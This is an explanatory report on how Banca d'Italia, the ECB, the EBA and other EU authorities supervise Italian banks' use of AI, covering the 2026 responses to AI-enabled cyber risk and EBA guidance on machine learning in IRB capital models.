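# How Banca d'Italia works with the ECB, the EBA and other EU authorities on AI in banking

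## Who supervises Italian banks, and which rules cover their AI

Banca d'Italia is Italy's central bank and national banking supervisor. Italian banks use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as assessing loan applications, detecting fraudulent payments and answering customers, and Banca d'Italia oversees this use together with European bodies. It supervises banks jointly with the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the euro area. It also votes in the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common banking standards. Since October 2026 it has also enforced part of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, under an Italian decree.

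The banking side of this arrangement is about a decade older than the AI side. Banking supervision has no separate authority for AI. The supervisors who check whether a bank is sound also check its AI, because a credit model or a chatbot is part of the bank's lending, IT and management. Which authority checks a bank's AI therefore depends first on who supervises the bank.

### Large banks and small banks

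The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which consists of the ECB and the national authorities of participating countries, has supervised euro area banks since November 2014. The ECB directly supervises significant institutions, while national authorities directly supervise less significant institutions under ECB oversight.

Every bank is less significant by default. According to the ECB's *Organisation of supervision and oversight for less significant institutions*, a bank becomes significant only if it meets at least one of several criteria. The best known is size: total assets above €30 billion. The list in Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* also includes:

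- assets worth more than 20% of the home country's GDP, unless the bank has less than €5 billion in total;
- a place among the three most significant banks in the country;
- subsidiaries in more than one participating country, with cross-border assets or liabilities above 20% of the total.

The GDP test is close to redundant in Italy, because a fifth of the country's GDP is more than €400 billion, and any bank that large already exceeds the €30 billion threshold.

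The ECB reviews every bank's status at least once a year. In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) reported 112 significant institutions as of 1 January 2026, which matches its *List of supervised banks*, and 1,828 less significant ones as of the third quarter of 2025.

Ten of the significant institutions were Italian in the third quarter of 2025 (ECB, 2025). *Banche, redditività ai massimi dal 2008*, a summary of Banca d'Italia's annual report by the bank workers' union Fisac CGIL, also gives ten groups at the end of that year, with about 80% of the system's assets. A year earlier there were 12, according to testimony by Banca d'Italia (2025). The latest count of the smaller banks is in the *Technical Note on Banking Regulation and Supervision of Less Significant Institutions* (2026), part of the International Monetary Fund's review of Italy's financial system. It gives 118 on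 31 March 2025, including six branches of banks from outside the euro area. The 118 together held about 9% of the system's assets.

A small bank does not count as "less significant" if it belongs to a significant group. Italy reformed its cooperative banks during the last decade, and most of them joined one of two large cooperative groups. Both groups are significant, so the ECB now directly supervises all 179 local cooperative banks inside them, as the IMF notes. The 39 Raiffeisen banks of South Tyrol do much the same kind of business but stayed outside the two groups, and Banca d'Italia supervises them.

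Some powers do not follow the division between significant and less significant banks. The ECB alone grants banking licences, for small banks as well as large ones; Banca d'Italia receives the application, investigates and proposes a decision. In exceptional cases the ECB can also take over the direct supervision of a less significant bank. Some tasks remain national even for the largest groups. Banca d'Italia's *Relazione sulla gestione e sulla sostenibilità* (2026), its yearly management report, sets out who holds which power. Banca d'Italia and Consob, the Italian securities regulator, are responsible for customer protection at banks, and Banca d'Italia is responsible for the fight against money laundering. National authorities therefore handle a customer's complaint about how a large bank treated a loan application, while the ECB supervises the quality of the bank's credit risk management.

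### From the supervisory team to the Governing Council

Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team, which supervises it day to day. Under the SSM Framework Regulation, the ECB's 2014 rulebook for working with national authorities, the team combines staff from the ECB and the national supervisors. An ECB coordinator leads it, and national sub-coordinators direct their colleagues' work. Banca d'Italia staff fill such posts. *Dalinda Clemente*, the Florence School of Banking and Finance's profile of a Banca d'Italia director, includes local coordinator of Joint Supervisory Teams among the roles in her career.

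The ECB-led team that supervises an Italian banking group can include supervisors from other countries where the group has subsidiaries. When Bulgaria entered close cooperation with the SSM in 2020, the ECB began supervising a Bulgarian subsidiary of an Italian group, and supervisors from the Bulgarian National Bank joined the parent's existing team.

The team plans its work each year within the priorities the ECB sets for all significant banks, which for 2026–28 include banks' AI strategies and controls. It analyses the bank's reports, meets its managers and checks that the bank fixes the problems supervisors have found. Inspectors also visit banks. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital. Such visits produced almost 63% of that year's new supervisory measures. Many inspection groups mix staff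 from the ECB, Banca d'Italia and other national authorities.

Some of what a team tells a bank is a recommendation and binds nobody. A legally binding decision takes a longer route:

1. The team prepares a draft, and the bank normally has a chance to comment before the decision becomes final.
2. The draft goes to the Supervisory Board, the body at the ECB that plans and carries out its supervisory work. The Board settles most cases in writing, with at least five working days for members to respond. If three voting members object to the written procedure, the Board discusses the case at its next meeting.
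3. The Board's draft goes to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, which brings together the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's central banks. The Council adopts the draft unless it objects within a set period, at most ten working days. It can reject the text but not rewrite it.

The last step exists because the EU treaties give decision-making power in the ECB to the Governing Council and the Executive Board. An ordinary regulation later created the Supervisory Board, which formally can only propose decisions.

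The ECB took 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025. The Governing Council adopted 1,154 of them in this way, and ECB managers took the other 1,395 under delegated powers. Nearly half of all decisions concerned whether a person was fit to run a bank. About 8% concerned internal models, the category in which a bank's use of machine learning is most likely to need formal approval.

Banca d'Italia takes part at each stage but does not control the decisions. Its staff sit in the teams. It has a member on the Supervisory Board, who must come from its own five-person Governing Board. The ECB's report lists Paolo Angelini in that seat from May 2025, and he became Banca d'Italia's Director General in April 2026. Its Governor, Fabio Panetta, sits on the Governing Council. The Supervisory Board has 27 votes, one each for the 21 participating countries, the chair, the vice-chair and the four ECB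 representatives. The law requires all of them to act in the interest of the Union as a whole. Banca d'Italia says that it exercises most of its powers over Italian banks collegially and, in return, takes part in supervising the banks of other countries. An ECB decision about an Italian bank's AI is therefore not evidence of what Banca d'Italia wanted.

The process is much shorter for a less significant bank. Banca d'Italia plans the work, does it with its own staff and makes decisions through its Governing Board, following guidelines agreed by the SSM's members.

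### What the EBA does

The EBA covers the whole EU, including countries outside the SSM, and mainly writes rules and guidance. It drafts technical standards, which fill in the detail of EU banking laws and become binding once the European Commission adopts them. It also issues guidelines on its own authority. These are not legally binding, but a national supervisor must declare whether it will comply with them and give reasons if it will not. The EBA also publishes non-binding reports and opinions, which often indicate the direction of future guidelines or standards.

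The EBA does not supervise individual banks, so it cannot inspect an Italian lender, approve its models or set its capital requirement. It has narrow last-resort powers, for instance where a national authority persistently breaches EU law. In the 2025 EU-wide stress test, for example, the EBA coordinated the work and published detailed results for 51 large euro area banks. The ECB then used the results in its own assessment of how much capital each bank should hold.

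Each EU country's national authority has one vote on the EBA's Board of Supervisors, which the ECB attends without a vote. So although the ECB supervises large Italian banks, Banca d'Italia casts Italy's vote on the EBA standards they must meet. Standards and guidelines need a qualified majority, plus a simple majority both among the countries inside the SSM and among those outside it.

Italy's voting member on the EBA's Board of Supervisors is Giuseppe Siani, head of Banca d'Italia's supervision department, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), published by the EBA. The same document lists him as Banca d'Italia's alternate on the SSM's Supervisory Board. The EBA's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) for Francesco Cannata, who runs Banca d'Italia's regulation directorate, lists him as an alternate on the Board of Supervisors. Siani also holds one of six elected seats on the EBA's smaller Management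 Board, and his term runs to October 2027, according to the EBA's *Members* page.

### Two sets of rules for one AI system

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. If the model overestimates how likely applicants are to repay, the bank makes bad loans and may hold too little capital to absorb the losses. This is a prudential problem, meaning it concerns the bank's soundness. If the model wrongly gives low scores to people from certain districts, those applicants lose access to credit, but the bank may lose almost nothing. The AI Act mainly addresses this second kind of harm, which prudential supervisors have limited reason to look for.

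Prudential rules rarely mention AI specifically. Capital rules set how much of its own funds a bank must have against its loans. If the supervisor approves, some banks can calculate part of this requirement with their own credit risk models, called internal ratings-based (IRB) models. Governance rules make the board answerable for the bank's risks and require independent control functions, whatever technique a model uses.

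The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed banks' IT since January 2025. The IMF's *Technical Note on Cyber Risk Supervision and Oversight* (2026) outlines DORA's five parts: management of IT risk, reporting of incidents, testing of defences, control of outside suppliers, and exchange of information about threats. An AI tool that a bank rents from a technology company falls under the supplier rules like any other IT service, and the bank may have to report a serious failure of the tool as an incident. The supplier rules matter a good deal in Italy because most of the smaller banks outsource their IT to a handful of providers. Banca d'Italia has carried out seven on-site inspections of such firms. Under DORA, the EBA and its two sister agencies for insurance and securities markets also oversee, at EU level, the suppliers most critical to European finance. Banca d'Italia staff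 take part in the joint examination teams for that work.

The AI Act resembles the EU's product safety laws. Much as with a lift or a medical device, the maker has to show that the system meets set requirements before it goes on the market, and a national market surveillance authority can check it afterwards. How strict the duties are depends on what the system is for:

- **Prohibited practices.** The Act bans a short list of uses outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm and certain kinds of social scoring.
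- **High-risk systems.** The Act permits these under strict duties. For banks the important entry is any system that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals or sets their credit score. Fraud detection is exempt, and a model that scores only companies is outside the entry altogether.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** A customer talking to a chatbot, for example, must be able to know that it is a machine.
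- **Everything else.** Most other systems, such as a tool that sorts internal documents, carry few or no specific duties.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products.

For high-risk systems, a firm's duties depend on its role. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs. A bank that deploys a credit-scoring system must also assess beforehand how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and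 deployer. A bank that buys one is normally just the deployer, but it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

To avoid duplication, the AI Act lets banks meet some of its duties, including most of those on quality management, through the internal governance that financial law already requires. Its preamble also states that systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. However, a bank may use the same estimate of default both to calculate its capital and to decide on a consumer's loan, and the second use is high-risk.

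A lender's size does not affect whether its credit-scoring system is high-risk, but who supervises the lender's soundness depends heavily on its size and type of licence. Banca d'Italia counted 184 non-bank lenders in Italy at the end of 2024. These firms grant credit without taking deposits from the public, and those that do not belong to a banking group are outside the SSM.

| Lender | Direct supervisor for soundness | The other authority's part |
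| --- | --- | --- |
| Large bank (significant institution) | ECB, through a Joint Supervisory Team | Banca d'Italia supplies team members and has a vote on the Supervisory Board |
| Small bank (less significant institution) | Banca d'Italia | ECB oversees, decides on licences and can take over in exceptional cases |
| Non-bank lender outside a banking group | Banca d'Italia | ECB has no supervisory role |

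## How the ECB and Banca d'Italia supervise banks' use of AI

The yearly cycle of supervision for large banks starts when the Supervisory Board sets its priorities for the following three years. The ECB's current list, *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, includes AI.

### From a list of priorities to one bank's review

The ECB names two priorities: resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, and resilience of operations and IT. Under each, it lists specific weaknesses that banks have to fix, with reviews and inspections to make sure they do. It lists AI separately, after these weaknesses, as a medium- to long-term strategy. Banks should know what they want from AI and control its risks, and the ECB will meanwhile work out how to supervise it.

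In 2025 the ECB collected data from banks on their use of AI and discussed individual applications with them. Its reviews and inspections in 2024 and 2025 confirmed that adoption was growing, and supervisors paid particular attention to credit scoring and fraud detection. For 2026–28 the ECB is continuing this monitoring but looking more closely at generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The main activity is a set of workshops with selected banks to establish which uses of generative AI matter for a bank's soundness. For example, a supervisor has much more reason to examine a tool that drafts the case for a large loan than one that drafts internal emails, even if both run on the same model.

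Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team compares the priorities with the bank's own weaknesses and writes an examination programme, which the bank receives at the start of the yearly cycle. The programme includes exercises that the ECB runs across many banks, and the team adds its own work, such as a "deep dive" into one subject at one bank. Riskier banks get closer attention.

The results feed into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the annual review in which supervisors score each bank. Supervisors compare the bank's practices with those of its peers, decide which shortcomings are serious, and discuss with the bank how and by when it will correct them. They may also impose bank-specific measures, such as better controls or more capital. If the bank falls behind, the ECB can take binding measures and impose sanctions.

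The workshops on generative AI fit only loosely into this sequence. The ECB lists thematic reviews, targeted reviews, deep dives and on-site inspections as the exercises whose results inform the SREP. The list does not include workshops, whose stated purpose is to improve supervisors' understanding. They are not tests of the banks, though a bank that describes a poorly controlled tool at one may well hear from its supervisory team afterwards.

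Supervisors can also record AI problems in the annual review (SREP) under existing categories, such as operational risk, IT risk and risk data. For example, a supervisory team that finds a scoring model running on unreliable data can record a data problem and act on it without waiting for the ECB to settle its approach to AI. The ECB considers good data necessary for using AI well, but banks' average score for handling risk data in the 2025 SREP did not improve on the year before. Operational and IT risk received the worst average scores.

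For small banks, the ECB's list is guidance that helps national supervisors set their own priorities "in a proportionate manner", so Banca d'Italia decides how much of the AI work to repeat and at which banks. Banca d'Italia surveys financial firms about their technology, writes to them about particular risks and inspects their IT suppliers. Its supervisors also address the use of AI in lending. In October 2026 Giuseppe Siani, the head of supervision, spoke about credit, innovation and supervision at a workshop on AI and European regulation, according to Banca d'Italia's *Intervento di Giuseppe Siani al workshop "Credito 2026"* (2026).

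### How many banks use AI, and who controls it

According to the ECB, over 85% of large supervised banks use AI. This figure doesn't measure how much banks depend on AI, since a bank with one fraud filter and a bank that uses AI throughout its lending both count as users. Banca d'Italia Governor Fabio Panetta said in his May 2026 speech, *The Governor's Concluding Remarks*, that among Italian companies in general, 30% use AI but only around 5% use it intensively.

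Banca d'Italia's evidence on Italian finance comes from its Fintech survey of banks and other financial firms. Of these firms, 79% include AI in their digital strategy, while 33% have rules and responsibilities specifically for AI. So more than half of the firms that include AI in their strategy lack them. This does not necessarily break any rule, because a bank's ordinary risk controls also apply to AI, but it makes it harder for an outsider to find out who in the firm is responsible for a given system.

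The survey also rates AI skills on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages appear to be 2.2 at significant institutions and 1.5 at less significant ones, which are smaller and have fewer people to spare for the subject.

These figures are not directly comparable. The ECB's figure covers AI use at large banks across the participating countries, while the 79% covers the strategies of several kinds of Italian firms, and a firm can include AI in its strategy while using little of it.

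### The 2026 response to AI-enabled cyber risk

In 2026 a more urgent problem took priority over this gradual programme. New AI models had become much better at finding flaws in software, which helps banks repair their systems but also helps criminals break into them. Supervisors were particularly concerned about Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic designed to find flaws in computer code.

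Banca d'Italia went public first, on 29 May, when Panetta disclosed that it was in touch with global AI providers ahead of the release of new models to the financial sector. It had also begun talks with national authorities, financial firms and those firms' IT suppliers. Za, who reported the disclosure in Reuters' *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks* (2026), named Anthropic among the AI providers and wrote that the aim was to ensure that new models are properly implemented once they are publicly available. Panetta announced no agreement or special access. Even so, such contacts are unusual for a banking supervisor, which normally deals with the bank that uses a product and perhaps with its supplier, but not with a developer before release.

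Three weeks later, on 18 June, the subject was discussed by Italy's macroprudential committee, where the country's financial authorities consider risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee called it essential for financial firms to look promptly for weaknesses in their systems, including with AI models that are already widely available (Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali, 2026). Some of the authorities present, which the minutes do not name, had already urged the firms they supervise to do so.

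On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the significant institutions. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) said that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing cyber risks but brings no entirely new ones. The ECB wanted banks to meet DORA's existing requirements faster and added no new rules. It also told banks to deal without delay with IT weaknesses that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and in the 2024 cyber stress test.

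Each bank had to assess how the threat affects it and send its Joint Supervisory Team an action plan by 31 October, with measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. For the short term the ECB wanted banks to:

- protect the systems most exposed to the internet;
- find and repair software flaws faster and in larger numbers;
- improve monitoring, including with AI tools under human oversight;
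- check that their IT suppliers can keep up.

Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated systems and get better at recovering from attacks. Buch also expected boards to examine whether they have enough IT spending and staff, and reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource.

In return, the ECB gave banks some relief. It postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections and other work case by case.

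Banca d'Italia followed with a letter on 17 July. Its *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026) calls on the intermediaries that Banca d'Italia supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and IT security. Diritto Bancario's *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), the programme of a course for practitioners, describes the request as joint with IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor. Banks, other intermediaries and insurers must assess what the most advanced AI means for their cybersecurity and report by 31 December on their exposure and whether their safeguards are adequate. Tanium's *La BCE esige un piano. Siete in grado di fornirlo?* (2026), a briefing by a security software vendor, adds that they must submit a work plan with the report.

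| | ECB letter | Banca d'Italia letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 7 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Addressees | Significant institutions | Smaller banks and other firms under Banca d'Italia's direct supervision; insurers through IVASS |
| What they must deliver | Action plan | Report on exposure and safeguards, with a work plan |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Time to prepare | Nearly 17 weeks | Nearly 24 weeks |
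| Recipient | The bank's Joint Supervisory Team | The national supervisor |

The ECB's and Banca d'Italia's demands overlap heavily. Both authorities start from DORA, and both want a bank to assess its own weaknesses and commit to fixing them. The emphasis differs slightly, since the ECB's main document is a plan, while Banca d'Italia's is an assessment with a plan attached. The details may differ too. Diritto Bancario's course on the requests of several authorities includes demands about the composition of the board. Buch's letter has none, so one of the other authorities seems to have gone further on this point.

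### Did the two authorities coordinate?

Neither the ECB's letter nor the accounts of the Italian letter show that the two authorities coordinated. Buch mentions neither Banca d'Italia nor smaller banks. Diritto Bancario calls the ECB's request "parallel" and says the Italian one came later, but it doesn't say that the two were planned together.

Still, the ECB's letter is unlikely to have surprised Banca d'Italia, which has a seat on the board that Buch chairs. Banca d'Italia also has a vote in the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB issued a formal warning about advanced AI models and cyber risk, dated 25 June and published on the same day as the ECB's letter. The warning already cites the ECB's request to large banks, including the 31 October deadline, and calls for a coordinated response because firms cannot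 deal with the threat individually (ESRB, 2026).

Banca d'Italia's own initiative also predates the letter. Panetta's talks with developers and suppliers began in May, and the Italian committee met in June. Most likely, the two authorities knew of each other's concerns, shared much of the analysis, and then each wrote to its own banks. This is an inference from dates and memberships, which do not show who influenced whom.

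The EBA and its two sister agencies (the ESAs) published common advice on 31 July, after both letters. The *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) encourages financial firms to adjust their IT risk management in three areas: prevention, detection and incident management. The ESAs want a coordinated approach and a level playing field across the EU, but they tell firms to take account of what their own supervisors expect. An Italian bank that already had a letter from its supervisor therefore gained a common framework but no new deadline.

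On 9 October, Banca d'Italia held a seminar in Rome on digital resilience and advanced AI (*Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). The timing was useful because large banks still had three weeks to finish their plans and small banks had almost twelve weeks to finish their reports.

### Whether a small bank faces the same expectations

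On cyber risk, supervisors treat large and small banks almost alike. DORA applies to both, and the two letters went out ten days apart with deadlines two months apart. For bad loans, rules for large banks can take much longer to reach small ones. Panetta (2026), in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, explained that the ECB's stricter treatment of bad loans made before 2019 did not apply to smaller banks. The ECB has now drafted guidelines telling national authorities to extend it to them, with exemptions for some banks and full effect only by the end of 2028.

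The ECB can formally extend a standard to small banks by instructing the national authorities, which then apply it with some discretion, as the bad-loan guidelines show. Buch's letter contains no such instruction. Small Italian banks face similar demands on AI and cybersecurity because Banca d'Italia chose to write to them.

Follow-up after the deadline may differ more than the letters do. The ECB promised that each large bank's supervisory team would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. It will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with significant institutions. The comparison could be at least as useful to small banks, but the ECB did not offer it to them. A small bank also does not normally have its own team of supervisors.

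Small banks also have fewer resources. In May Banca d'Italia reported that less significant institutions remain less profitable and less efficient, although their capital had risen to 18.6% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). This capital helps a bank survive a costly incident, but the bank still needs engineers to prevent one. Panetta traced the recent difficulties of some small banks mainly to weak corporate governance, and the control of AI also depends on governance.

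Most small banks outsource their IT to the same few providers, so much of what a small bank can promise in its report depends on what its provider will do. Sharing providers helps supervisors because one repair can protect many banks, but it also lets a weakness at a single provider expose many of them at once.

Banca d'Italia has responded by starting a programme of on-site inspections that includes providers not classed as critical, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The firm, which advises companies on such inspections, says they are already having a significant effect on providers and their clients. For small banks, the inspections may matter more than the letter because they reach the people who maintain the software.

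Banks are treated less equally outside cybersecurity. The ECB's workshops on generative AI include only selected banks, and a small bank's experience with a bought-in chatbot or scoring tool is unlikely to shape the ECB's approach. Some of this difference is deliberate, since supervisors are supposed to ask less of simple banks than of complex ones.

### Whether the supervisors have the skills and data

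In a foreword to an international report on payments, Panetta wrote that central banks must give technology, data and cybersecurity as much attention as financial markets. Radiocor's *Panetta*, a news agency report of 29 October 2026, quotes him as saying that this takes more technological expertise alongside economic and legal expertise. He was writing about central banks in general and did not say how many such specialists Banca d'Italia has or lacks. The Fintech survey does not give this figure either, because its skill scores describe the supervised firms.

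Panetta reports that the IMF, in its 2026 assessment, judged Italy's financial system positively and acknowledged the contribution of effective supervision. That judgment covers supervision as a whole and is based largely on work supervisors have done for decades, such as reducing bad loans. It is weak evidence that they can judge whether a bank has understood its own AI.

If most of the small banks and non-bank lenders that Banca d'Italia supervises report separately, it will receive more than 200 reports at the end of the year, not counting those from payment firms and other intermediaries. The ECB, by comparison, asked for about 110 plans from across the participating countries and has a team for each bank. The reports to Banca d'Italia will come from simpler firms, many of which share the same few IT providers, so the reports may repeat one another. Repetition would save reading time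 but make it hard to tell whether a bank has examined its own position or copied its provider's answer.

Several bodies separately collect data on ordinary uses of AI. The ECB gathers it from large banks, and Banca d'Italia surveys Italian intermediaries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, ran its own survey for a project on AI in Italian finance. Among other things, it advises the Italian authorities to coordinate how they collect data on AI and to clarify what they expect of firms. Without common definitions, a supervisor cannot tell whether a small bank uses less AI than a large one or just describes it differently.

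In 2026 the ECB also postponed its IT risk questionnaire to February 2027. This freed banks' specialists for urgent repairs, but the ECB will receive its regular yearly data five months late. The action plans partly make up for the delay because they are more recent and more specific. However, they only set out what banks intend to do, so supervisors still have to check whether banks have done it.

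Better data would help most with understanding banks' dependence on suppliers. Radiocor's *Banche* reports that Buch told euro area finance ministers on 9 November that AI could improve fraud detection and credit assessment but could also deepen banks' dependence on outside providers. A supervisory team sees this dependence one bank at a time. To learn how many banks, large and small, would be in trouble if a single AI supplier failed, the ECB and Banca d'Italia have to combine their information on the banks each supervises.

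## The EBA's work on machine learning in capital models

Since 2021 the EBA has been working out the terms on which banks can build internal ratings-based (IRB) models with machine learning, in which a computer estimates the relationships between variables from data with little human intervention. A flaw in an IRB model can change a bank's capital requirement at once, whereas a flaw in a chatbot or a fraud filter affects the bank's capital only if it causes losses.

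### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

An IRB model first sorts borrowers into grades by risk, a step that supervisors call risk differentiation. The bank then gives each grade a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Supervisors call this risk quantification. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) sets the formula that turns the PD into capital. For retail loans that are not in default, it is:

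$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R} \times G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \right]$$

- *K* is the capital the bank needs for each euro lent.
- *LGD*, loss given default, is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- *R* is the correlation, a measure of how far borrowers get into trouble at the same time. The law sets it at 0.15 for home mortgages.
- *N* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and *G* is its inverse.
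- *G*(0.999), about 3.09, stands for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

The term with *N* gives the share of borrowers who would default in that very bad year. The formula then subtracts the PD, because banks should already cover the losses of an average year with provisions. Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 times *K* times the amount lent, so a bank that must hold 8% of them as capital needs *K* per euro lent. Older versions of the formula also multiplied the result by 1.06, but the latest EU reform, CRR3, removed this factor.

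The example below uses a €10 billion mortgage portfolio with an LGD of 20%. The first two columns compare an old model, which puts the PD at 1%, with a new one that puts it at 0.8%. In the third column, the average PD is still 1%, but the new model splits the portfolio into a safe half and a risky half.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.8% | Half at 0.2%, half at 1.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults in the very bad year | 11.0% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
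| Risk-weighted assets | €2.51 billion | €2.16 billion | €2.23 billion |
| Required capital | €200.5 million | €172.6 million | €178.6 million |

Lowering the PD to 0.8% reduces the capital the bank needs by €28 million, or 14%, although its borrowers are no safer. If the new estimate is right, the old model overstated the risk, but if it is wrong, the bank has €28 million less capital to absorb losses than the rules intend.

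The third column matters more for machine learning. Better sorting of borrowers alone saves €22 million, because required capital rises more slowly than the PD. The risky half has nine times the PD of the safe half but needs only about four and a half times the capital. The bank's capital requirement therefore falls whether a model really separates good borrowers from bad ones or only appears to.

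The output floor limits these savings by stopping a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below a set share of what the standard risk weights would give. The share is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. A mortgage for 80% of a home's value normally has a standard risk weight of about 37%. 72.5% of that is about 27%, which is more than either model in the example produces (25% and 22%). A bank with only such mortgages would save no capital by using the new model once the floor applies in full and the temporary reliefs for mortgages have ended. A bank with a wider mix of assets might still save some, because the floor applies to its total.

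### What the EBA asked and what banks answered

When the EBA took up the subject in November 2021, banks' capital models did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Banks already used machine learning to decide on loans but avoided it for regulatory purposes, partly because they expected supervisors to reject it. The EBA wrote its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) to find out what was stopping them and to propose principles for prudent use. The paper focused on complex models, which have many parameters, need a lot of data and can capture non-linear relationships, rather than on ordinary regression, the usual technique in IRB models.

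The consultation ran for three months and received 14 responses, eight of them from associations. Both the associations and the individual firms included Italian respondents. In its follow-up report, *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023), the EBA warned that the answers reflected short experience or only expectations. Fourteen responses are a weak basis for conclusions about European banking, even if each association represents many banks.

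The banks that used machine learning, or planned to, applied it mainly to PD models, where its main use was to sort borrowers. Some used random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, to choose variables for a more conventional model. Machine learning was less common in setting the PD of each grade. One respondent explained that this step needs long-run averages, and new data sources often do not go back far enough.

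Some banks also built challenger models, which run alongside the official model to test it. This is a cautious way to start, because the challenger does not set the bank's capital. Only a few respondents mentioned a third use, estimating the value of the property securing a loan. Supervisors in several countries told the EBA that this use was probably more common than the responses suggested, and that some projects were already being implemented. In one country, an outside company was developing the system.

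### The concerns and the recommendations

Overfitting was the main statistical concern. An overfitted model fits random variation in its training data as well as the real patterns, so it performs better on past borrowers than on new ones. It also tends to understate capital requirements, because it spreads its risk estimates for borrowers too far apart, and a wider spread lowers the requirement, as the third column of the example shows. One respondent noted that the problem is harder where defaults are rare, since complex models need many examples to learn from.

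Banks also reported that they needed staff who could build and check such models, though they generally did not plan to outsource development. Explainability was another difficulty, since more accurate models are often harder to understand. The most common remedy was Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the variables that produced it. The EBA reports that 40% of respondents used it, but 40% of the 14 respondents would be 5.6 banks, so the figure is probably a share of all the tools mentioned.

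The EBA repeated its 2021 recommendations almost unchanged. It did not ban any technique. It recommended that banks:

- train the staff who develop and validate the model, and give managers documents that explain its main drivers;
- avoid extra variables, unstructured data such as free text, and complex methods where something simpler works about as well;
- check how each variable affects the result and whether the effect makes economic sense;
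- test the model on borrowers and periods that were not in the training data;
- examine whether ratings are stable, because a model that reacts quickly to current conditions can make capital requirements jump.

It also recommended that staff who override a rating understand how the model reached it. Otherwise they may correct for something the model has already taken into account.

The main addition in 2023 was about model updates. A bank must assess every update to an official model under the rules on model changes, and it cannot avoid approval by splitting a big change into small ones. The EBA saw little need for frequent updates, since credit risk should not change quickly. Challenger models can retrain themselves freely as long as the official model stays the same.

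### The complaint that nobody knew what supervisors would accept

The French Banking Federation (FBF) reported in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning in IRB models. The FBF's reasons were that such models were hard to interpret and implement, and that banks did not know whether the regulator would accept them. One member was considering a random forest to predict which defaulted borrowers would recover, because simpler methods did this badly.

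The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and other firms in wholesale markets, made the same complaint at greater length. Its *Response to Discussion Paper Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022) argued that such a model was a doubtful use of resources without some assurance that it would be accepted. AFME asked, for instance, whether a bank could use a complex model as its official one if the results could be explained fully in statistical terms but only partly in business terms. It added, in the copy of its answers on the EBA's website, that current rules seemed to prevent banks from updating a model more often than every few years.

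AFME also made a financial argument, citing a Bank of Spain paper in which one machine-learning method cut IRB capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. The FBF, however, expected CRR3 to limit the gain over simpler methods. The output floor supports this view, at least for banks whose internal risk weights are far below the standardised ones.

The EBA answered only part of the complaint. It clarified how the rules on model changes apply, but declined to decide which models might be acceptable for which purpose. Banks got principles to work from, but still had to build a model before they could learn their supervisor's view. One argument for this approach is that the same random forest can be sound on one portfolio and useless on another, but the approach gives banks little help in deciding whether to spend money on a model.

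AFME's own evidence suggests that the obstacle did not rule out all machine-learning models. Before the EBA finished its work, supervisors had already approved a company rating system in which one AFME member used machine learning to assess the text of annual reports.

### What the ECB expects now

For large banks, the ECB's *Guide to internal models* has since become more important than the 2023 report. The ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning in July 2025, after the industry asked for clarification. An update in June 2026 removed material on another subject but kept the machine-learning expectations, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026). The guide sets out how the ECB interprets the CRR and how it will check whether a bank complies, but it is not law.

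Much of the section repeats the EBA's principles in stricter form. Banks must justify a model's complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance. Where the link between a variable and the result is not obvious, the ECB expects tools that measure how much each variable influences the model as a whole and how much the key variables influence any single rating. Banks must also check these tools at least once a year, because they can give a wrong explanation for a correct rating.

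This largely settles AFME's question about business sense. A bank can use statistical tools to support its case, but the ECB still expects an economic rationale for the model and its variables.

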